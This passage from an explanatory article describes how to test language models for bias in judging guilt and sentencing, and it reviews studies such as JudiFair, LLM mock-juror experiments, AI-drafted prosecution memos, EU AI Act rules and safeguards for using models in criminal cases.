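| B | The footage of him walking back comes before the messages | No change |
| C | The man tells the same facts as "I" | Little change, since the evidence is recorded |
| D | A sentence about a bad smell on a train comes first | No change |
| E | Someone who was not there adds, "I am sure he stole it" | Little or no change |
| F | The messages are missing | A clear fall |

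Version F guards against a model that passes the other tests by giving the same answer to everything. The test then takes five steps.

1. Write the six versions, and check that B to F each differ from A in only one respect.
2. Run each version 20 times, alternating between them, in a new chat each time and with the chatbot's memory switched off. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) cites evidence from 12 models that earlier turns in a conversation can shift later judgments.
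3. Record every probability, then calculate the average and the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers vary) for each version.
4. Compare each average with A's. For 20 runs each, the standard error of the difference is the square root of (*s*₁² + *s*₂²) ÷ 20, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two standard deviations. A difference of more than twice the standard error is unlikely to be chance.
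5. Apply the threshold to each answer, and count how many verdicts fall on each side in each version.

Suppose version A averages 67 and version B 74, both with a standard deviation of 8. The standard error is about 2.5, so the 7-point difference is probably real. But if a test includes four comparisons that should show little or no change, chance alone would produce at least one apparent effect nearly one time in five. Any surprising version is therefore worth running again before drawing a conclusion.

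A real effect may still leave the label unchanged. With thresholds of 10% and 91%, averages of 67% and 74% both mean "not proved", and the reader can report the range. If the order of the evidence moved the answer from 88% to 94%, the label would change from "not proved" to "guilty" without any new fact, and the reader should not use that model to call the man a thief.

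## Testing whether the identity of the accused or the victim changes the answer

A tester can use the same method to look for prejudice, changing only the identity of the accused or the victim in the café file. The accused man might become a woman, a dentist or an immigrant, or the phone might belong to somebody else. Some personal facts, unlike the order of the evidence, should change the answer, and a test that ignores this will penalise a model for applying the law.

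### Personal facts that matter in law

Age is the clearest example of a trait that can change the answer. Under the Chinese definition of theft, the offender must be at least 16, so a model should change its answer if the accused is 14 instead of 30, but not if he is 50. Official duties can matter too. A phone that a restaurant owner gives to a cousin is a present, but it may be a bribe if the owner gives it to an inspector who is about to visit the kitchen.

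Sex, race, religion, wealth and birthplace are not part of the definition of theft, but a personal fact outside the definition can still be evidence. If the man says he mistook the phone for his own, poor eyesight makes that more believable, so a tester who changes his eyesight from poor to good weakens his defence. Poverty is a harder case because a prosecutor might call it a motive. But many poor people never steal, so a large change in the answer would be hard to justify.

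Other facts affect the sentence but not the verdict. A court may give a 17-year-old a shorter sentence than a 30-year-old for the same theft, although both are guilty. A tester therefore has to decide whether the model is judging guilt or choosing a punishment. Most of the published tests concern punishment.

### JudiFair and the length of sentences

Hu, Xue and colleagues ran a very large test of this kind in *LLMs on Trial* (2025), which they presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Their dataset, JudiFair, starts from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and 65 labels, each a kind of fact that should make no difference. The labels have 161 possible values in total, such as male, female or non-binary for the defendant's sex. Writing every value into every judgment gives 177,100 versions. Many labels concern the victim, the judge, the prosecutor or the defence lawyer, and some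 concern procedure, such as whether the court broadcast the trial online.

Hu and colleagues did not vary labels that matter in law, such as a defendant's occupation in bribery cases or the age of defendants under 18 or over 75.

In JudiFair, each of 16 models played a judge and returned a crime, a verdict, a type of punishment and a prison term in months. The models could answer "not guilty", but the analysis used the prison term, so JudiFair measures sentencing rather than guilt. The prompt showed a sample answer with a guilty verdict for intentional homicide and a term of 180 months, which may have made the models more likely to convict and to give long sentences.

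The main results cover 15 of the models at temperature zero.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | Share of judgments in which the output changes when only the label's value changes | 21% on average, from 7.5% to 59% |
| Bias | A systematic tendency to give longer or shorter sentences for one value of a label | More than chance would explain in 14 of 15 models |
| Imbalanced inaccuracy | A larger gap between the model's sentence and the court's, in either direction, for one group | More than chance would explain in 14 of 15 models |

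A model can be biased even when it is equally accurate for each group. In an example from Hu and colleagues, courts sentence both men and women to 150 months, and a model gives men 100 months and women 200. The model is harsher on women, but its error is 50 months for both groups.

The inconsistency figure includes random variation. When Hu and colleagues raised the temperature to 1, inconsistency rose to between 28% and 84%, while the number of significant biases fell, probably because the extra randomness hid the biases without removing them. The figure for imbalanced inaccuracy has a different weakness, because each case had only one real defendant. When the test changes that defendant from a man to a woman, it compares the model's sentence for the woman with the court's sentence for the man.

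The evidence of bias is firmer. The analysis made 96 comparisons for each model, and at the 10% significance level about ten should look significant by chance. Each model had between 12 and 39 significant results. But most of the effects were small, and they were not all in the same direction. This table shows roughly how much three of the models lengthened or shortened the sentence.

| Change to the defendant | GLM-4 | GLM-4 Flash | Gemini Flash 1.5 |
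|---|---|---|---|
| From a man to a woman | −3% | +6% | +11% |
| From Han Chinese to an ethnic minority | +2% | −9% | −12% |
| From a million yuan in savings to none | −5% | −11% | −5% |

Hu and colleagues write that models with a gender effect generally favour women, as human courts tend to, but two of these three gave women longer sentences. The two GLM models give different results for both sex and ethnicity, even though they come from the same family. Bias in one model is therefore a poor guide to whom another will favour.

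Some of the strongest effects came from legal procedure. GLM-4's sentences were about 6% longer, and Qwen2.5-72B's about 7% longer, when the authorities had detained the defendant or imposed other restrictions before the trial. The UN Human Rights Committee warns against treating pre-trial detention as a sign of guilt, yet it seems to have influenced the sentences these models gave.

More accurate models tended to be more biased. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model that learns to imitate the sentences courts impose also learns the courts' prejudices. They found no improvement in newer models, but all 16 models they tested came out between January 2024 and January 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

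### A stolen phone in Warsaw

*Bias or Justice?* (Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka, 2025) used a case much like that of the man at the station. In its invented Polish indictment, someone hides a smartphone in a jacket pocket, leaves the shop without paying and gets about 50 metres before security guards stop him. The defendant admits the theft and says he could not afford the phone, so only the sentence was left to decide. The study ran every version of the indictment 50 to 100 times on each of three open models, all now old.

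Sentences for the same act varied widely. One model, Mixtral, gave men anything from no prison term to 40 months. Its averages were 8.9 months for men and 6.6 for women, but with so much variation the difference could easily be due to chance. Another model, Gemma, gave women born in Warsaw 4.5 months on average and women born in the Middle East or Africa 2.4, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Testing only for harsher treatment of immigrants would not have detected this difference.

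In the experiment on education, Mixtral gave defendants with a law degree shorter sentences than those with a technical secondary education (5.3 months against 8.0). But the researchers had also changed the defendant's job and wages to match the education, so any of the three could have caused the difference.

### A mock trial repeated with models

One of the few experiments that did measure guilt is *LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025). It gave GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet an eight-page transcript of a sexual assault trial, which Fraser and colleagues had used with human mock jurors in 2023. The transcript's 24 versions varied the defendant's race (Black or White), his job (landscaper or dentist), the number of accusers (one or five) and how long the accuser had waited to report the assault (5, 20 or 35 years). Each model judged every version 32 times, for 2,304 judgments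 in all.

Sun and colleagues report the effects on the verdict as odds ratios, which compare the odds of a guilty verdict in two versions. The last column converts each ratio into the new chance of conviction for a defendant who would otherwise have had a 20% chance.

| Comparison | Odds ratio | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| White instead of Black | 1.58 | 28% |
| Dentist instead of landscaper | 1.25 | 24% |
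| Five accusers instead of one | 18.16 | 82% |
| Report after 5 years instead of 35 | 1.60 | 29% |

Only race and occupation are clear tests of prejudice here. Sun and colleagues also treat the effect of multiple accusers as a bias, because courts often restrict evidence of other offences and people can give it too much weight. But accusations from five people are some evidence against a man, unless the accusers have influenced one another. A long delay may also affect how well a witness remembers. The size of these effects might be wrong, but a model that ignored both the number of accusers and the delay would not obviously be fairer.

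The human mock jurors had also been harsher to the White defendant. The models may have relied on a stereotype about the crime, since they rated the White defendant as a more typical sex offender. If so, the effect could disappear or reverse for theft, and a tester would have to repeat the experiment for each type of crime. The models answered the questions about stereotypes, including one about their fear of appearing racist, just before they judged guilt, so the questions might have influenced their judgments. However, a pilot study without those questions had already found the bias against White defendants.

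The defendant's race had no significant effect on the probability of guilt that Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigned. But its probabilities hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points compared with 9.6 for GPT-4o and 11.8 for o1. It may have treated Black and White defendants alike partly because it gave nearly everyone a probability close to 62%. The model with the best reasoning, o1, was no less biased than the others.

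On average, the models put the probability of guilt at 64%, compared with 59% for people, yet they convicted in only 21% of judgments, compared with 49% for people. They seem to have used a higher threshold for conviction. Whether the models appear harsher than people therefore depends on whether a test measures probabilities or verdicts.

Sun and colleagues also showed the models two versions side by side and asked which defendant was more likely to be guilty. GPT-4o and o1 showed no bias against the White defendant in this comparison, although both had given him a higher probability of guilt when they read the versions separately. o1 chose the landscaper over the dentist every time, whereas the models had judged the dentist slightly more harshly in separate readings. A user therefore can't find out whether a defendant's background affects a model's judgment by asking it to compare two people.

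### Changing the victim

The victim's identity can matter more than that of the accused. *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) drew on 11,270 quarrels from the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used. GPT-4o rewrote each quarrel in four versions, one for each combination of a male or female narrator with a male or female other person. Four models then decided whether the narrator was to blame.

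| Model | Verdicts that flipped | Flips that favoured women | Odds of blame, narrator a woman | Odds of blame, other person a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | 73% | × 0.65 | × 9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.2% | 73% | × 0.48 | × 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 6.3% | 64% | × 0.74 | × 3.5 |
| Qwen-32B | 19.1% | 64% | × 0.91 | × 2.7 |

All four models were somewhat more lenient when the narrator was a woman, and much harsher when the narrator's behaviour affected a woman. Some of the changes in verdict must be random, because GPT-5 mini gave its usual verdict only 90% to 93% of the time when it judged the same text repeatedly. But chance does not explain why most of the changes favoured women.

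The effect would look smaller to most users than it does in the odds ratios. These measure how the odds shift within a single quarrel, and in most quarrels the verdict was too clear for the shift to change it. Verdicts that flipped in favour of women outnumbered those that flipped in favour of men by between 1.7% and 5.2% of comparisons.

In one quarrel, a man refused to move near his partner's university because the degree seemed unlikely to justify the cost. None of the four models blamed the narrator when the partner was a man, but three did when the partner was a woman. Llama's explanation, for example, was that he had put money before her educational goals. Changing the partner's gender also turns a same-sex couple into a different-sex one, so Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis on 6,855 quarrels that did not involve romantic partners. Making the other person a woman still multiplied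 the odds of blame by two to four in every model.

These are everyday disputes, not crimes, but they suggest an addition to the phone test. Besides changing the suspect, the tester should change the owner from a man to a woman, since the owner's sex has nothing to do with whether the suspect meant to keep the phone.

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) describes a smaller experiment that tested sympathy for victims directly. Five models rated the moral character of Lucia, a student who lends her iPad to a classmate, who either returns it or breaks it. Lucia acts the same in both versions, but the models rated her 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale when the iPad was broken. People in an earlier study raised their ratings of victims by about 0.5. A model that rates a victim's character more highly might also be more likely to accept her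 account, though Liu did not test that.

Liu's second scenario described a sexual assault. In one version, the victim had first consented and then asked to stop. People in earlier research thought less of such a victim than of other victims, but the models did not. However, ChatGPT 5 Instant gave the woman the maximum score of 9 in every version, including the one with no assault, so its scores could not show a difference. Three of the five models gave no usable answer to the version without prior consent.

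The same study tested the halo effect, in which one impressive trait influences unrelated judgments. The models read about a doctor or a receptionist who had embezzled from patients. DeepSeek V3.1 sentenced the doctor to 3.1 years and the receptionist to 2.1. Three other models gave the two defendants sentences within about three months of each other, and the doctor's was not always longer. Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answer. People in earlier research gave the more prestigious defendant about eight months more. DeepSeek's gap may not be prejudice, because a court could reasonably think that a doctor who steals from patients has betrayed a greater trust.

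When a company had discriminated against its staff, the models awarded the staff 1.6 to 3 times as much compensation if the company was prestigious. An expert witness's university made little difference to the models. They rated a death sentence 0.1 to 0.6 points out of 10 more likely when the expert came from Ohio State instead of Yale, compared with 1.5 points for people. All these averages are based on ten answers per prompt. Liu reports the sentences in the embezzlement case but not how often each model found the defendant guilty.

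### When the right answer is "unknown"

Developers more often test for bias with short questions. The best-known set is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), published in 2022. According to Hu and colleagues, it has 58,492 examples covering nine social categories, including age, nationality, race and religion. In a question of this style, a man born in Warsaw and a man born in Lagos might be sitting near a phone when it disappears, and the model has to answer who took it. The text gives no evidence against either man, so the right answer is "unknown". A model that names the man from Lagos has relied on a stereotype. A second version adds the missing information, such as footage of the man from Warsaw putting the phone in his bag, and the model should then name him.

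BBQ directly tests one part of the presumption of innocence, because it penalises a model for accusing someone without evidence. Anthropic gives BBQ its own section in a system card, the report a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safety tests.

A high score on BBQ is limited evidence that a model would judge guilt without bias. A program that always answered "unknown" would get every question of the first kind right, so the companion versions are necessary, but they are easy too because the added fact settles the matter. Most criminal files fall between the two. Footage may show the man taking the phone, for example, but not what he meant to do with it. BBQ also includes "unknown" among the answers, while somebody who asks a chatbot "Is he guilty?" doesn't offer that option. Even a model with 99% accuracy could make all its errors against the same group, so accuracy has to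 be read together with the direction of the errors.

BBQ puts both people in the same text, and Sun and colleagues found that models can behave differently when they see two people side by side. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) instead uses a program that writes open questions about a given attribute and keeps refining them to draw out biased answers. A model then scores the answers from other models, including GPT-5. Open questions are probably closer to how people use chatbots, but the scores depend on the scoring model's judgment.

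A speaker's dialect can also affect a model's judgment, even when no label states the speaker's race. Sun and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Hofmann and colleagues gave language models statements in African American English or Standard American English, without mentioning race. In imagined criminal cases, the models were more likely to convict the speakers of African American English and recommended harsher punishments for them. Those models are several generations old, so the result is a reason to test newer models but may not describe them. A test that changed only the words "Black" and "White" would not detect a response to dialect. A tester could instead write the man's statement in the café file as "I didn't mean to keep it" in one version and "I ain't mean to keep it" in the other.

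### Equal treatment and innocent defendants

A model can pass every test of equal treatment and still be dangerous to anyone accused. We can compare two imaginary models that each judge 100 innocent men and 100 innocent women.

| | Innocent men labelled guilty | Innocent women labelled guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 60 |
| Model B | 20 | 10 |

Model A wrongly labels 60 men and 60 women as guilty, while Model B wrongly labels 20 men and 10 women. Model B is safer for both sexes, even though it treats them unequally. Its developer could make it pass the equality test by having it wrongly label 10 more women, which would help nobody. The presumption of innocence protects each defendant against the accusation, and an innocent man who is labeled guilty is no better off because the model would have mislabeled a woman too.

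In real models, too, consistency does not guarantee accuracy. In JudiFair, GLM-4 Flash changed its output least often when a label changed, in 7.5% of judgments, but its sentences differed from the courts' by an average of 73 months, one of the largest errors. A small DeepSeek model changed its output in 55% of judgments and had the smallest average error, 46 months. Across all the models, the error averaged about 65 months, or 219% of the real sentence. Most of that error must come from sentences that were too long, because a sentence that is too short can be off by at most 100%. Hu and colleagues describe the models as several times harsher than the courts, so removing every difference between groups would still have left defendants with excessive sentences.

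A model could give the same verdict regardless of the defendant's identity and still often be wrong. In Jeong and Lee's experiment, GPT-4.1-mini with a structured prompt labelled about 60% of the acquitted South Korean defendants guilty. If changing the defendants' sex or birthplace had never changed a label, the model would still have had a perfect score for equal treatment.

Changing one word also leaves in the file any evidence that exists because of who the defendant is. Suppose the officer at the station searched the man, but not the other passengers, because he looked foreign. The tester can replace "born in Lagos" with "born in Warsaw", but the file still contains the phone the officer found. A model that gives the same answer to both versions has not corrected for the officer's choice of whom to search.

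A better test combines identity changes with cases in which the right answer is known. The tester could take 100 theft files with no evidence that the defendant intended to keep the property, so that the right answer is "not guilty", and run each one with a male and a female defendant. Suppose the model returns "guilty" for 50 of the men and 60 of the women. If these were 200 unrelated cases, a gap of ten could easily be chance. But because each file appears in both versions, the tester can count the files where the answer changed. If 14 changed from not guilty to guilty when the defendant became a woman, and 4 changed the other way, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 3% of the time, so the model is probably biased against women. It also returned "guilty" for at least half of the defendants of each sex without evidence of intent, and closing the gap between men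 and women would not fix that.

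## Using a model in charging decisions and in court

A prosecutor who receives the café file has to decide whether to charge the man, and a model may now write the first draft of the memo recommending whether to do so. American state courts take in roughly 15 million new criminal cases a year. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo, 2026) describes companies that offer to reduce this workload. ProsecutionAI advertises a first draft of the charges and promises to cut a day of work to an hour. Callidus calls its product "a Turbocharged ChatGPT for Criminal Law". Some prosecutors' offices already report using AI to draft charging documents.

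### Twenty police reports and 140,000 memos

To find out what such memos would recommend, Pulvino and colleagues obtained real police reports from Buffalo, Seattle and Oklahoma City and picked 20 at random. All 20 concerned shoplifting, drug possession or possession with intent to sell, and all recorded an arrest. The researchers then wrote a second version of each report, adding a legal flaw. Eight flaws were minor, such as a small inconsistency. Four were moderate problems with the reliability or admissibility of the evidence, and eight were severe enough to undermine the case, such as an unconstitutional search.

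Each report appeared in 30 versions, each with a different suspect name. Half the names were typical of Black men and half of White men. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, processed every version 30 times under each of four prompts. It wrote over 140,000 memos and gave each a score for how strongly the case pointed to prosecution. In two prompts, a prosecutor asked whether to file charges, and in the other two, a defence lawyer asked what the prosecutor was likely to do. Each role had a short prompt and a long one that asked for a detailed memo and explained the scoring.

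The table shows the average scores implied by the coefficients of their main regression. A score above 50 favours prosecution.

| Prompt | No planted flaw | Minor flaw | Moderate flaw | Severe flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, prosecutor | 80 | 76 | 74 | 49 |
| Long, defence | 74 | 70 | 68 | 39 |
| Short, prosecutor | 88 | 85 | 85 | 60 |
| Short, defence | 85 | 83 | 83 | 70 |

Switching from the prosecutor's prompt to the defence lawyer's lowered the score for an unaltered report by only three to seven points. Minor and moderate flaws lowered the score by about four to six points with the long prompts and by less with the short ones. A severe flaw lowered it by 35 points with the long defence prompt and by 15 with the short one. The suspect's race made a difference of about half a point, too small to distinguish clearly from chance.

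Some of the memos were poorly reasoned. In one report, the police stopped a person only for handing out flyers on a public pavement, which the US Constitution protects, and then found one or two grams of crack cocaine. A court would probably exclude the drugs because the search was unlawful, but the memo recommended prosecution and cited the "seriousness of the offense". Another report mentioned that the suspects had paid for the items, but the defence memo listed leaving without paying as a weakness in their case. The model did better when the problem was obvious, such as when the report stated that the police had the wrong people.

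### A high score may be correct

No human prosecutor scored these reports, so the study has no benchmark to compare the averages with. The police had arrested a suspect in every case and found drugs in many, so a recommendation to charge may often have been right, and a score of 80 is not in itself evidence of bias.

Pulvino and colleagues reply that many American offices now drop such minor cases or send the suspect to a diversion programme, such as treatment or counselling, instead of prosecuting. The model gave average scores of 68.5 to a school student caught with a marijuana vape and 70.9 to someone accused of shoplifting $13 of goods. Voters elect most local prosecutors in the United States, partly for their policies on cases like these, and Pulvino and colleagues worry that a private company's model could quietly replace those policies with its own. The concern is reasonable, but the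 prompts did not include the office's policy. An office that diverts first-time shoplifters could add that policy to the prompt, though nobody has tested whether the scores would reflect it.

The defence scores are even harder to interpret because they are forecasts. A lawyer who expects the prosecutor to charge an arrested suspect will usually be right but may still think the case is weak. So a high score under the defence prompt doesn't show that the model failed to take the defendant's side, because nobody asked it to argue for him.

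The prompts also used different scales. The long ones used a scale from 0 to 100, with 50 for an evenly balanced case. The short prosecutor prompt used a scale from 1 for certain dismissal to 10 for certain prosecution, but described the score as "the certainty of our recommendation". A model might therefore have given a 9 to a case that clearly called for dismissal, and that score would have counted as strong support for prosecution. This may explain part of the gap between the long and short prompts.

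Comparing the two versions of a report gives much stronger evidence, because it does not depend on knowing the right score for the original. If the planted flaw means the case should not go ahead, the score should fall below 50 wherever it started. Under the short prosecutor prompt, the average stayed at 60. However, there were only eight severe flaws, and the researchers judged their severity themselves.

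Their analysis of the memos' text is rougher. They report that 36% of the memos that noted a legal problem still recommended prosecution. But they found these memos by searching for words such as "footage", "accused" and "weak", which could easily appear in a memo about a sound shoplifting case. Their search terms did not include "Fourth Amendment", the part of the Constitution that restricts searches.

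GPT-3.5 Turbo is also several generations old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a current model. The closest evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who found that Gemini-3.1-Pro was fairly good at recognising Chinese cases with insufficient evidence. This suggests that newer models would miss fewer weak cases, but it doesn't show whether they would notice an unlawful search in an American police report. Pulvino and colleagues expect newer models to have biases of their own, and they may be right, but identifying those biases would require a new test.

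### ChatGPT as a Greek defence lawyer

In *The biased co-counsel*, Voutyrakou and Voutyrakos (2026) told ChatGPT, running GPT-5, to act as an experienced Greek defence lawyer in a rape case. To make the facts ambiguous, they specified that the two people knew each other and had been drinking, and that the accuser reported the events late. They ran the prompt 90 times, changing only whether the accuser was a woman, a man or a transgender woman.

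The model made mistakes that could hurt a client. Since 2019, Greek law has treated sex without consent as rape even if there was no violence, but the model relied heavily on the absence of injuries and the accuser's normal behaviour afterwards. It used the defendant's good reputation to suggest that he had misunderstood the situation, although under Greek law a previously honest life matters only to the sentence. Its strategy was also incomplete because it planned only for opposition from the prosecutor. In Greece, the accuser can also have a lawyer at the trial who questions witnesses and introduces evidence.

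The prompt was partly responsible, because it included instructions to consider alcohol, delay and the lack of injuries, and to give ten reasons why somebody might make a false or exaggerated allegation. Voutyrakou and Voutyrakos write that the model completely ignored scientific evidence about alcohol, but in their results it listed toxicology among the missing facts that could help in nearly every run. They did not give the task to human lawyers, who might have made some of the same arguments.

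The invented motives are more worrying because no fact in the case supported them and they changed with the accuser's identity. The model suggested pressure from a partner or family in 28 of 30 runs when the accuser was a woman, and professional sabotage in 26 of 30 when the accuser was a man. A defence lawyer may want a list of possibilities to investigate, but presenting one in court without evidence could harm both the accuser and the client. Jeong and Lee's simulated lawyer had to quote the facts and could answer "No Objection", whereas a model told to list ten motives will probably produce ten regardless of what the case file contains.

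### Jurors and a confession with a name removed

Lawyers also use models to guess how a jury will react. In an American joint trial, one defendant's confession may implicate the other. If the person who confessed does not testify, the other defendant cannot question him, so courts sometimes require the prosecution to remove the other defendant's name from the confession. Judges then have to guess whether jurors will still work out who is meant.

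Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, tested whether models could help with this guess. They recruited about 1,200 jury-eligible American adults online and described a robbery trial of two men, George and William. Each participant read one of four versions of George's confession, which either named William, called him "the other person", replaced his name with a blank, or implicated him only when combined with William's own testimony. Participants then rated from 0 to 10 how much more likely they were to find William guilty because of the confession.

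The researchers first let models invent the jurors, who included a 102-year-old marine biologist and DJ, and Michael Scott, the manager in the television comedy *The Office*. For the main test, they gave each model the sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education of each real participant and asked it to answer as that person.

| | Average size of error | Average error, with direction |
|---|---|---|
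| People, compared with the human average | 2.03 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.52 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.93 | +0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.36 | −2.34 |

Harrington and Stillwell conclude that all three models fell short of human jurors. The shortfall was clearest for Claude, whose simulated jurors rated the confession more than two points weaker than people did, while Gemini's rated it somewhat stronger.

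The case against GPT-4.1 is less convincing, because 2.03 is the wrong benchmark. It measures how far people's ratings lay from the human average, so a program that gave every juror the average rating would score 2.03 while showing no disagreement among them. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a program that reproduced their full spread but could not tell which person gave which rating would have an average error of about 2.03 × √2, or 2.9. GPT-4.1 did better than that. But its errors could cancel out between the four confessions, and a judge would need to know how the wording changed the ratings.

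Unlike real jurors, the participants read only a paragraph, were told to believe George, and did not discuss the case with anyone. Even an accurate simulation of their answers would therefore be only a rough guide to what 12 people would decide after a trial.

Harrington and Stillwell then fine-tuned a small open model, Mistral-7B, on the human answers. Its ratings came much closer to the participants' ratings. But they had not yet set aside data for testing, so the model may have learned the typical answers to these four confessions without getting better at predicting reactions to a new one.

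### When lawyers defer to the computer

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's suggestion despite contrary information, makes a prosecutor less likely to notice what is wrong with a bad memo. Pulvino and colleagues describe a flight simulator experiment in which people with an automated alert system missed events that it did not flag and took wrong actions that it suggested. Similarly, a prosecutor might overlook an unlawful search because the memo leaves it out, or file a weak charge because the memo recommends it.

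The best evidence they cite from the courts is a 2024 study of American judges by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac. The judges saw a score for each defendant's risk of reoffending, and the recommended sentence changed at certain cut-offs. Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just above a cut-off with those just below it. These defendants should be very similar, so a clear difference in their sentences probably comes from the score and the recommendation. On average, judges gave longer sentences to those with the higher scores.

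This shows that the scores influenced judges, but not that the judges were wrong to follow them. The study also found that judges seemed to use the scores less over time, so their deference may not last. A written memo could influence readers more than a score because it gives reasons, or less because readers can check those reasons. Pulvino and colleagues did not show their memos to prosecutors, so their experiment did not test this.

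The harm depends on both the tool's errors and how often people defer to it. Suppose 100 files each contain a flaw that should end the case, and a prosecutor working alone would mistakenly charge 10 of them. With a tool, the prosecutor adopts the recommendation without thinking in a quarter of the files and decides the rest as before. If the tool recommends charging in 60 of the 100 files, the expected number of mistaken charges is

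0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 10 = 22.5

That is more than twice as many as without the tool. If the tool recommends charging in only five of the files, the same habit reduces the mistakes to about nine. Deference to a good tool can therefore help, but an office has to know the tool's error rate on flawed cases to tell whether it will. The calculation also assumes that the prosecutor reads the other files as carefully as before, which may be optimistic.

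### Predicting a crime and assessing evidence of one

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of whether someone took part in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime.

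Recital 42, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, bases the ban on the presumption of innocence. It says that people "should always be judged on their actual behaviour", not on predictions based only on characteristics such as nationality, place of birth, debt or type of car.

Suppose a program flags the man as a likely thief before any phone goes missing, because he is in debt and lives in a certain district. He cannot offer an alibi, because nothing has happened yet. His debt and address would also be the same whether or not he ever stole anything, whereas footage from the café records what he did.

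Predictions of this kind can also be wrong about most of the people they flag, which matters when officials treat a high-risk label as a fact about an individual. Pulvino and colleagues report that only 20% of the people whom COMPAS, an American risk assessment tool, flagged as high risk for violent crime went on to commit one. COMPAS uses questionnaires as well as criminal records, so it may fall outside a ban on predictions based solely on profiling.

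A model can blur the distinction even after a crime, for instance by inferring from the man's debt that he meant to keep the phone. That inference uses a profile in place of evidence of intent, though the ban probably does not apply because the file also contains footage of the taking.

### Rules that apply now and rules that start later

The Act treats some other uses in policing and the courts as high-risk, which means it allows them under conditions. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence in a criminal investigation or prosecution. It also includes tools that help judicial authorities interpret the facts and the law and apply the law to a case. Developers will have to test high-risk systems for accuracy, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Voutyrakou and Voutyrakos note that the rule on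 human oversight is partly a response to automation bias.

Most of these duties have not started. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date for the Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The summary adds that not every AI system used in law enforcement counts as high-risk. *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, gives 2 August 2030 as the date for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. The original Act used that date for systems already on the market when the rules began, so the 2030 date probably gives police forces and courts more time to deal with older tools without delaying the rules for new ones.

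In December 2026, the EU's ban on prediction from profiling applies, but its high-risk duties for tools that weigh evidence do not. The right to a fair trial applies to both uses. Some countries have added their own rules for courts. Spain lets judges use AI to summarise material and help with drafting but forbids it from issuing final decisions, according to *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem*, a review of the use of AI in courts.

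The same review describes two approaches from outside the EU. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing if the score did not determine the sentence and the judge gave independent reasons. Reports to the judge also had to warn about the tool's limitations, including its secret method and possible bias. In Singapore, pilot projects in small claims cases use AI to summarise documents and guide users. Some tools show suggestions only after a person has written an outline, and the courts keep the prompts and outputs in case of an appeal.

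Wisconsin's rule depends on judges reaching their own conclusions after seeing the score. The Singapore procedure changes the order of work, which seems more likely to limit automation bias, although the review gives no measurements of its effect. Both concern decisions other than those about guilt, but a prosecutor's office could easily adopt the Singapore procedure.

### Uses that could help, and their safeguards

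Searching for overlooked defences is probably the best use of a model in a criminal case. *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem* recommends "missed-norms" prompts, which instruct a model to list legal rules that a draft does not address. In the café case, the model might flag that the officer recorded no reason for searching the man's jacket, that nobody traced the second customer, or that the draft never discusses intent. A lawyer can check each point against the file in a few minutes, so a mistake by the model wastes little time, whereas a mistaken recommendation to charge could lead to a trial.

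There is some reason to think models can do this well. Elena Kagan, a justice of the U.S. Supreme Court, said in 2025 that Claude had done "an exceptional job" on a difficult question about a defendant's right to confront witnesses, the same area of law as the redacted confessions. A model that analyses such a rule well may still be poor at predicting how jurors will read a confession, so an office should test each use separately.

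The wording of a model's output also affects how much it influences people. In an experiment that Pulvino and colleagues cite, AI advice to call the police influenced people responding to a crisis far more than a message that only flagged a risk of violence. A tool that writes "the report gives no reason for the search" should therefore leave more of the judgment to the prosecutor than one that writes "dismiss" or "charge".

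Each use needs safeguards against its own likely errors.

| Use | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| Searching for missed defences | The lawyer reads the file first. The model quotes the passage behind each point, or names the missing fact. Nobody treats an empty list as evidence of guilt. |
| Drafting a charging memo | The prompt includes the office's policy. The prosecutor records a provisional decision before opening the draft. |
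| Forecasting a charge or verdict | The output is labelled as a forecast. The office compares past forecasts with what happened and keeps them out of the case against the defendant. |
| Preparing a defence | A lawyer who practises in that country checks the law and removes any motive that no fact supports. |
| Simulating jurors | The user checks the simulation against real people's answers to cases it has not seen. |
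| Research for a judge | Someone opens every cited source, and the judge writes the reasons. |

The last safeguard addresses a problem that has already occurred. Two American federal judges had to withdraw rulings after lawyers found invented quotations and descriptions of parties who were not in the case. An intern in New Jersey had used ChatGPT for legal research, and a law clerk in Mississippi had drafted an order with Perplexity, an AI search tool. Checking the quotations against the cited cases would have shown that they were false.

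An office can also test its own procedure by adapting the planted flaws from Pulvino and colleagues' experiment. A senior lawyer could take closed files, write a serious flaw into copies of some of them, and give the whole set to prosecutors who use the tool and to others who don't. Comparing how many flawed files each group would charge measures the combined effect of the tool and the people reading it. The unaltered files show whether either group has become reluctant to charge anyone.

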